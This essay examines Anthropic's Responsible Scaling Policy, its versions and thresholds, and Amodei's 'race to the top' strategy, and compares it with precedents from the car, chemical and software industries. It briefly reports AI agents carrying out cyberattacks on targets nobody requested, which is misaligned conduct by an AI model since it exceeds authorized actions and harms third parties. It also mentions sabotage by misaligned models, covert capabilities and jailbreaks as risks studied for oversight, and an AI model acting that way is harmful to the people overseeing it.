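# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Race to the Top

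## What the policy requires and what a race to the top means

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from those models. The company uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic also hoped that the policy would influence other companies through what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and so improve one another's practices.

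Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning that it trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind are two others. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, this legal form obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Experts consulted for Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the arrangement left the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

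Competition could erode safety because safeguards cost money and take time, and some make a product less useful. A company that holds back a model for further testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Each company might prefer that all of them be careful, yet each has reasons not to be careful alone. A race to the bottom occurs when companies weaken their safety practices to keep up with one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) named commercial incentives as the driver of this race.

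Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, warns that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument supports common rules for the whole industry. It also gives a careful company a reason to keep building, which is the source of much of the disagreement about Anthropic.

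### How an if-then commitment works

The RSP began as a set of if-then commitments, promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the company will have stated safeguards in place before going further. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it recalled that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces. Nobody could write detailed rules for abilities that no model yet had, but a company could still name a warning sign and decide in advance how to respond.

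A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses one such threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

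The "then" covers both use of the model and theft of it. To control use, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get around the safeguards. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic (2026) therefore listed planned controls on its policy page, such as requiring several people to authorize access to the weights, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

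Anthropic switched on these protections for the relevant models in May 2025. Deciding when a model needs them has been harder than the if-then form suggests. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In doubtful cases, Anthropic has applied the protections as a precaution.

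### AI Safety Levels and the other thresholds

Anthropic's name for the protections in this example is ASL-3. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a tier of safeguards, an idea that the company borrowed loosely from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In the 2023 policy the levels described models as well as safeguards:

- ASL-1 meant systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program.
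- ASL-2 meant models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but whose help was too unreliable to be useful or added nothing to what a search engine offers.
- ASL-3 meant models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed low-level autonomy.
- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet.

Since version 2.0, the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) has referred only to safeguards, and capability thresholds describe the model abilities that call for them. In version 3.0 Anthropic stopped listing controls for future levels, which it found too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk from its systems is low, and keeps the ASL labels for protections already in use.

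Version 3.4 has three thresholds besides the one for novices and weapons. One covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new chemical or biological weapon with consequences as severe as COVID-19 or worse. Another covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage their developer's work and make a later catastrophe more likely.

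The remaining threshold concerns automated research and development, above all research on AI itself. A developer whose models help build better models could reach all the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automation. Dramatic acceleration means double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold scale-up (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives roughly 81-fold (9 × 9). Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

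Even with that much arithmetic, the threshold is hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's evidence with access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later Anthropic amended its prospectus to state that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, taken alone, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic was judging itself, and outsiders could see only part of the evidence.

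### The versions and the present structure

Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023, version 2.0 on October 15, 2024, version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. The policy now separates the commitments Anthropic intends to keep whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

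A few commitments fall between the two and apply only under stated conditions about what competitors are doing. For example, if Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it did pause the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported.

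Much of the policy now depends on two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal, from February 2026, was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as met in October, ahead of the January 2027 target. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic believes its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses eight separate claims to support its case on sabotage by misaligned models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Outside review is mandatory when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold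 and its public version omits information important for judging the risk.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each report. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the case for going ahead depends heavily on low marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The policy thus allows Anthropic to proceed when the overall risk is high, provided that it explains why and both bodies approve.

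### Four intended effects

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic listed four effects that it had hoped the RSP would have, and assessed how each had turned out.

Anthropic intended the policy to be an internal forcing function. Making safeguards a condition of training and launching models would get a large and growing staff to finish them sooner. Anthropic counts this as a success, and credits the need to comply with ASL-3 for its increasingly accurate classifiers. It also hoped for a race to the top, in which other companies would introduce similar policies that might become industry standards or shape legislation, and it counts this as a success too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks from frontier developers. This order of events is consistent with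 Anthropic's account but does not prove it, because a common cause, such as a government request to several companies at once, could have produced the same sequence.

The other two hopes worked out less well. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would create more consensus about risks, because the company could take its evidence to other developers and governments and urge them to act, but the ambiguous test results described above made its case weak. Anthropic had also hoped that by the time models needed protections no company could build alone, governments would see the danger and coordinate. It now describes government action on AI safety as slow. To illustrate the difficulty, it cited the research organization RAND's judgment that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

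This is Anthropic's assessment of its own work, and it is not entirely favorable. The successes came at a level of risk where Anthropic could implement the safeguards by itself. The disappointments concern the higher levels, where its plan had always depended on others.

### What the race to the top is supposed to be

Amodei uses "race to the top" for a broader strategy than spreading written policies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several channels of influence. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes rivals to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei also rejects the common misreading that the term means a careful company trying to finish powerful AI before careless ones do.

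Amodei's main example comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. The mechanism is plausible, and it would work even if rival executives did not care about safety. But the evidence is thin, since Amodei named neither the practices nor the companies, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Outsiders could check the claim by asking which practice spread, to which companies, and when.

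Amodei conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field," even as it helps a company raise other companies' standards. A safety practice that spreads to every laboratory might lower the risk from each model while the competition behind it brings more dangerous models sooner. A race to the top reduces risk overall only if better practices across the industry remove more risk than faster or fiercer competition adds.

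The strategy raises two questions. The first is whether Anthropic made its rivals safer. Showing that it did requires evidence that those companies changed what they do, beyond the documents they publish, and some reason to think they would not have made the changes anyway. The second is whether the policy restrains Anthropic or gives it license to carry on. If the policy is a restraint, there should be models that Anthropic delayed, or money that it gave up, because of it. If it is a license, its main effect is to reassure employees, investors and governments, who then accept a pace of development that they might otherwise have resisted.

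## How Anthropic has stated the strategy since 2021

When Anthropic (2021) announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million, it said nothing about influencing other companies. The money was for research that needed a lot of computing power and was meant to make AI systems more reliable, easier to steer and easier to understand. Amodei said the company's goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them in ways that benefit people. For the time being, it would concentrate on research.

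Amodei has since explained the founding differently. He and his co-founders had worked at OpenAI, where they saw early that AI models improve at almost every mental task when developers give them more data and computing power. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the group left at the end of 2020 because it felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking seriously the need to build this technology well. In a November 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he had given a reason closer to the race to the top. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people he trusted and carry out his own. If the result appealed to recruits and the market, he said, "people will copy it."

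In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic grew out of a belief that AI would be less dangerous with the company in the industry than without it. This belief is hard to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

These explanations all date from years after the event. The 2021 funding announcement was short, so the founders may have thought about changing their rivals without mentioning it there. But the idea was also nearly absent from a much longer strategy statement that the company published in March 2023.

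### The case for working on frontier models

The argument of Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was mainly about research. Anthropic thought AI might transform society within a decade and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It gave four reasons for studying the problem on the largest models:

- Some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability.
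- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow a written set of principles.
- The models that worried Anthropic most did not exist yet, so researchers needed to learn how safety methods and model behavior change with size.
- If large models turned out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence would probably have to come from experiments on large models.

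These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for a safety-minded company to build and sell its own, since researchers could in principle get access in other ways. Anthropic answered that research was not enough, and that it also needed an organization able to put new safety methods into real systems quickly.

The company acknowledged "a difficult trade-off." Its safety work might speed up dangerous technology, but if it was too cautious, its researchers would be studying systems far behind the frontier. It said that as a precaution it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It had also kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

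Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months, and that Anthropic had been unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race." He thought the decision had real commercial consequences, because Anthropic might otherwise have launched before ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a race began anyway. The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to give up an early lead, but also that one company's restraint achieves little when another is ready to launch.

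Anthropic said its next steps would depend on how hard safety turned out to be. If existing methods were largely sufficient, the company's choices would matter less. If safety was difficult but achievable, Anthropic would identify the risks and spread safer ways of training models. If nobody could control a system much more intelligent than people, it would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent anyone from building such systems. Anthropic added that it should act as if this last case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise.

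In *Anthropic*, a published note on the essay, Matuschak found this unpersuasive. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate, Matuschak argued, and the company had not explained how it would resist them or why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. The criticism is mostly fair, although two passages in the essay pointed toward the later strategy. In one, Anthropic suggested that if safety research also made models more valuable to users, other developers might invest more in safety. In the other, it promised "externally legible commitments" to develop models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later this promise became the RSP.

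### Competition enters the plan

By September 2023 Anthropic was describing its rivals' behavior as something it could change. When it announced the RSP that month, it said the policy would implicitly require it to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Training could resume once the safeguards were finished, which would give Anthropic a commercial reason to solve the safety problem. Meanwhile, it could use its strongest existing models to help develop the next set of safeguards. Anthropic hoped that if other frontier developers adopted the same standard, the result would be a race to the top in which competitive incentives were "directly channeled into solving safety problems."

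This claim is more specific than the general idea that companies copy good behavior. Companies would still compete to build the most capable model, but each would have to complete its safeguards to stay in the competition. This works only if companies keep the requirement in place. If a company can loosen its own policy, that is an easier way to resume training than solving the safety problem, and it has a reason to do so when its rivals have weaker policies. Anthropic described the commitments as its current best guess and expected to revise them often.

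Anthropic also credited ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, with originating the framework that inspired the policy. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, and it called the policy the first of its kind when it welcomed similar commitments from more than 16 companies before the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Amodei presented the RSP in November 2023 at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), he said the policy could guide other developers and serve as a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation." Anthropic also argued that reliable independent tests would let smaller companies compete with large ones on the same safety evaluations. Within two months of the policy's launch, Anthropic's public strategy thus included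 both imitation by other developers and regulation. Anthropic's intentions do not show whether a voluntary policy made legislation more or less likely.

### Setting an example, and its limits

Before 2026, Amodei gave his fullest account of the race to the top in his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. His main example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Co-founder Chris Olah led an early team on it, and Anthropic published the results even though the work had no commercial use for three or four years. Other companies then took up the subject, some because the work inspired them and others because, as Amodei put it, "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor." When interpretability drew a recruit to Anthropic, he asked them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. He said interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere.

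This version of the recruiting story is more useful than the one in the November 2026 essay because it names the practice that spread, but it still gives no companies or dates. Another plausible explanation is that published results persuaded other laboratories to invest in interpretability, whatever their recruits said. In 2021 Anthropic listed interpretability among the subjects its team had worked on before the company existed, so the field already had a following.

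According to Amodei, a practice stops being a competitive advantage once others copy it, and Anthropic then has to find a new one. He said it would count as success if a rival copied Anthropic's good practices and then beat it in the market, because the aim was a better equilibrium for the whole industry. He cited OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, as a further example because it had much in common with Constitutional AI. He also credited rivals, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that sometimes "they do something great and we follow them."

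He did not think that example was enough. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that if three of five companies were careful and two were not, some dangers would remain just as serious. He also doubted that the public could trust companies, including his own, to keep voluntary promises without oversight. He therefore wanted one standard for everyone, but a narrow one, because badly designed rules could turn people against regulation for years. That month, he told a summit in San Francisco that testing "absolutely" had to be mandatory, The Edge Singapore reported.

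SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, resembled the RSP in several respects. Amodei said Anthropic came to feel positive about the bill after lawmakers accepted some of the company's suggestions, while Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were mostly strongly opposed. OpenAI and Google had by then adopted voluntary policies similar to Anthropic's, but the strategy had not led them to support a law based on similar ideas.

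In 2025 Anthropic continued to present the RSP as a model for others. The version that took effect in May called for risk governance that was "proportional, iterative, and exportable." "Race to the top" also became one of the company's stated values. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic told its staff and the public that it wanted to "constantly set the industry bar" for safety and security and "drive others to do the same."

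Opponents used the phrase against Anthropic. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told Fortune (2025) that Amodei was lobbying for "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, and that this was "not a 'race to the top'." Nvidia had its own interest, because Amodei also supported limits on chip exports. But its complaint identifies a real difficulty, since a rule that makes the industry safer may also favor the company that already complies with it. Support for such a rule is therefore poor evidence of motive.

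### From setting an example to asking for limits

Amodei's position on government changed considerably during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called voluntary action by companies, and efforts to get others to follow, "a no-brainer." He expected some government action to be necessary too, but favored limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. In February, Anthropic rewrote the RSP and complained that governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first.

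Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. By June, Amodei had written that these "are not enough." Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for the gravest risks, including biological weapons and loss of control, and government power to block dangerous models.

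In September Amodei argued for slowing the improvement of AI itself, for two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

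Amodei still thought that proposals for a pause in 2023 had "made little sense." The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or practice significant deception, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument has some force for research on how models misbehave, but it is less convincing as a general case against an earlier slowdown, because he also listed public deliberation about how to use the technology as a benefit of extra time. Legislators could have used that time in 2023 whatever the models could do.

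In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcome it expected. It treated the pace of progress as a given. By September 2026 Amodei was treating that pace as something companies and governments could choose. He presented his plan as a way to encourage a race to the top, although Anthropic could take only the first step on its own: giving outside evaluators lasting access inside the company.

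### The channels in the November 2026 essay

Amodei defines a race to the top most fully in the second pacing essay, as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using forces like those of a market to spread them. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people pursuing their own interests can produce a result none of them planned. He thinks people underestimate this influence because it is decentralized and often implicit.

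The channels Amodei named depend on competition to different degrees. A published safety technique can spread simply because it works. Pressure from recruits, customers and the media works only if companies are competing for staff, sales or a good reputation. Public analyses of risk depend on governments and citizens acting on them. His evidence is about hiring. He wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice.

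In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) liked the recruiting mechanism but pointed out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The company they rejected would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. It might still adopt the practice, and Mowshowitz thought the results were usually good. But a company that adopts an expensive practice because of a false signal has little reason to maintain it once it learns the truth.

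Amodei denied that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI first, but he thought a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, though it also speeds up the field. He added in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was running two races at once and drawing others into both. He considered this a bad tradeoff because he thought even Anthropic's safety practices fell far short.

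### What has stayed the same and what has shifted

Anthropic has consistently held that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it, and that a safety-focused company should therefore work at or near the frontier. It has warned since at least March 2023 that working there could speed up the technology. Since the Bletchley summit, it has said that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation. Amodei was calling for mandatory testing two years before he proposed slowing down.

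The RSP has become less central to Anthropic's stated strategy. In September 2023 it was the mechanism meant to turn competition toward safety. By November 2026 Amodei was listing the channels as published techniques, responsible practices in general and public risk analysis, and he had turned to legislation for limits that would bind every company.

Anthropic's position on legislation has also changed. In an October 2025 statement, Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, while supporting California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The passages Mowshowitz quotes from the November 2026 essay call for a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas.

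Anthropic's position has changed most on whether it should be first. In 2022 it held Claude back partly to avoid starting a race, and in 2023 it argued only that safety research must not fall far behind the frontier. In 2024 Amodei said it did not matter who won. By 2026 he was arguing that a company in the lead has more influence, and he wrote that Anthropic had sometimes sacrificed its "commercial lead" for its mission. The original case for frontier research cannot support this newer position, because a company in second place can still study powerful models. The case for leading depends on how much more readily rivals copy the leader than other companies, and Amodei has offered little evidence of this beyond his experience of hiring.

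## Precedents in other industries and the tests they suggest

Older industries have longer records of how safety practices spread than AI does, and outsiders have measured some of the results. Four cases are useful: a carmaker that gave away a design, a chemical company that came to support limits on its own product, a trade association that wrote a code for its members, and a software company that set deadlines for others.

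### Volvo's three-point seat belt

On August 13, 1959, Volvo delivered the first car with three-point safety belts as standard equipment to a dealer in the Swedish town of Kristianstad. Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats before joining the company, designed the belt. Earlier car belts, mostly lap belts, protected people poorly at high speed. Bohlin combined a lap strap with a diagonal one, anchored low beside the seat, so that the pelvis and chest took the force of a crash.

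Volvo patented its seat belt design but let anyone use it for free. According to Volvo, most customers and other carmakers still took several years to recognize its value. The company ran crash tests before launching the belt in the United States in 1963. Its 1967 report on a year of collisions involving Volvo cars in Sweden found that belts reduced injuries by about 50–60%.

Seat belts were standard in all new American cars from 1968, according to SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention*. Germany allowed lap belts on rear seats until July 2004, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* by the German patent office (DPMA).

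Volvo estimates that the belt has saved more than a million lives, although it concedes that no worldwide statistics exist. The benefit is not in serious doubt, but Volvo's share of the credit is less clear because American doctors had been calling for belts in cars since the 1930s.

### DuPont and the end of CFCs

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. This was in effect an if-then commitment, and DuPont itself decided when the condition was met.

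DuPont at first argued against regulating CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how its position changed. In the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained available. British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. In 1986 DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company publicly supported international limits.

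DuPont also had a commercial reason. CFCs had become barely profitable. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and it expected few competitors to be able to make them. Substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. The critical case study *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, who had led the United Nations Environment Programme, as saying that CFC patents had also expired. DuPont officials denied that patents influenced the decision.

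In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by around the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont's support had broken the industry's united opposition. Rivals came around "more or less grudgingly," according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), and France's Atochem resisted until the end of the negotiations. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs completely. One of its executives had argued that other producers would do so first if DuPont waited. An official at its British rival ICI said it had long been clear that CFCs would disappear.

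Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and within a decade production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) tested whether this was easy because companies already had substitutes, as some writers believe. She compared 14 candidate substitutes with chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, or by about 135% using a second method. The patents climbed gradually, whereas they should have jumped once and then leveled off if companies had been hiding finished inventions. This is good evidence that the treaty caused much of the innovation. DuPont helped bring the treaty about, but its example alone had not led the rest of the industry to change.

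### Responsible Care

The main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

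The codes required companies to run certain programs but not to achieve specific results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Members graded their own progress each year, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

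In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the program cut pollution faster than non-members. They used reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

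Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure, by 0.045 standard deviations a year at the firm level. The gap was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a stricter one that controlled for lasting differences between firms. The stricter analysis had little usable data, because its estimate could be based only on firms that joined or left during the period.

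King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. Members may have had fewer easy improvements left, or may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, so this is weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed their improvement. But King and Lenox found no evidence that it sped them up. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50% over the decade, so a member could have pointed to real progress that the program did not cause.

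In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded that Responsible Care had since replaced its old codes and added a security program with outside verification. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

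### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It reports each flaw privately to the company or project responsible, which has 90 days to release a fix. If the deadline passes without one, Project Zero publishes the technical details. Google's researchers had previously let software makers choose the date for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) recalled that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

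Google was not the first to set a disclosure deadline. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's deadline to the rest of the company, it cited a 45-day policy at the security coordination center CERT, a 90-day policy at Yahoo and a 120-day policy at ZDI, a program that reports software flaws. It also invited other researchers to copy its own policy word for word.

Software makers took an average of 52 days to fix bugs reported by Project Zero in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier (Schoen, 2022). Schoen suspected that deadlines had become standard and that companies had learned from one another. But the samples were small, the team's choice of targets had changed, and companies may fix these bugs faster because they know Project Zero will publish them. The figures do not show that companies now fix bugs reported by others faster.

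By July 2025, Project Zero had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and software makers had fixed 95.5% of flaws in time. The same rule applies to Google's own products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, last updated on November 3, 2026, still lists a 90-day deadline for flaws reported to Apple on October 30.

Google bears some of the burden of this practice, but most of it falls on other companies, which hurry because they fear publication. The case is therefore better evidence that a credible penalty influences companies than that a good example does.

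### Why some practices took hold

The four practices differed in cost, in how easily buyers and outsiders could observe them, and in whether governments later required them.

| Practice | Cheap? | Visible to buyers? | Verifiable? | Later backed by law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt | Fairly cheap: a simple device with a free design | Yes | Yes, by inspection and crash tests | Yes |
| CFC phase-out | No, but DuPont expected to profit from substitutes | Partly, mainly in spray cans | Largely, through production data and atmospheric measurements | Yes, by treaty and national law |
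| Responsible Care | Cheap to join, but real pollution cuts could be expensive | Barely | Not under its original rules, though federal data allowed a check | No, although separate laws covered pollution |
| 90-day deadline | Cheap for Google, less so for other software makers | Mostly to security specialists | Yes, from published dates | No, Google enforces it by publishing |

The seat belt and the CFC phase-out changed their industries most clearly, and the law eventually required both. Project Zero has worked without a law because it has its own means of enforcement. Responsible Care began with no penalties or outside checks. King and Lenox contrasted it with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which had the support of a federal regulator and, by one scholar's account, greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

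Visibility to buyers seems to have mattered less than Amodei's account of customer pressure would suggest. Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for CFC substitutes that did not appear in consumer products as for those that did. In the 1970s, though, consumer pressure pushed companies to remove CFCs from spray cans before American regulators acted.

### Testing who was first and why others followed

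A claim of leadership passes a basic test if dated records show that the supposed leader adopted a practice when its rivals lacked it, and that the rivals took it up later. The claim fails if the rivals already had the practice or were well on the way to it. The test requires a precise description of what spread. Volvo passes for Bohlin's seat belt design but not for seat belts in general. Google fails for disclosure deadlines because it did not originate them, though it may have made them more common.

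A further test is whether the evidence rules out a common cause, because the order of events alone does not show influence. After 1987 every large CFC producer faced the same science, treaty and shrinking market, so the others' following DuPont is weak evidence that its example influenced them. Trade-association codes raise the same problem, since Nash observes that they have emerged in industries the public already distrusts.

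Rivals' actions suggest copying if they adopted the practice before the outside pressure began, reproduced unusual details of the leader's version, or wrote in internal records that they were responding to the leader. The evidence is stronger if companies under the same pressure, but with less contact with the leader, did not adopt the practice. The claim fails if the companies adopted it at about the same time, soon after a shared pressure began, and nothing else links them. Dugoua's comparison group is a good model, but an industry with only a few large companies may not have a suitable comparison group. If nobody can distinguish copying from a shared response to pressure, the claim remains unproved.

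A leading company can also help create the common cause. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs made the Montreal Protocol easier to reach, and the treaty then changed what DuPont's rivals did. This influence is real, but showing it requires evidence that the company changed what the government did.

### Testing substance and persistence

Responsible Care shows why it matters whether companies copied the substance of a practice or only its form. A published policy with the right headings is poor evidence that they copied the substance. Better evidence would be a delayed product, money spent on safeguards, or a measured improvement over similar companies that did not adopt the practice, preferably checked by outsiders. The claim of a race to the top fails if adopters set their own targets and behave no differently from before.

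Copying only the form of a policy can do harm. King and Lenox argued that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Regulators and campaigners then find it harder to identify the worst performers, which gives the worst performers more reason to join.

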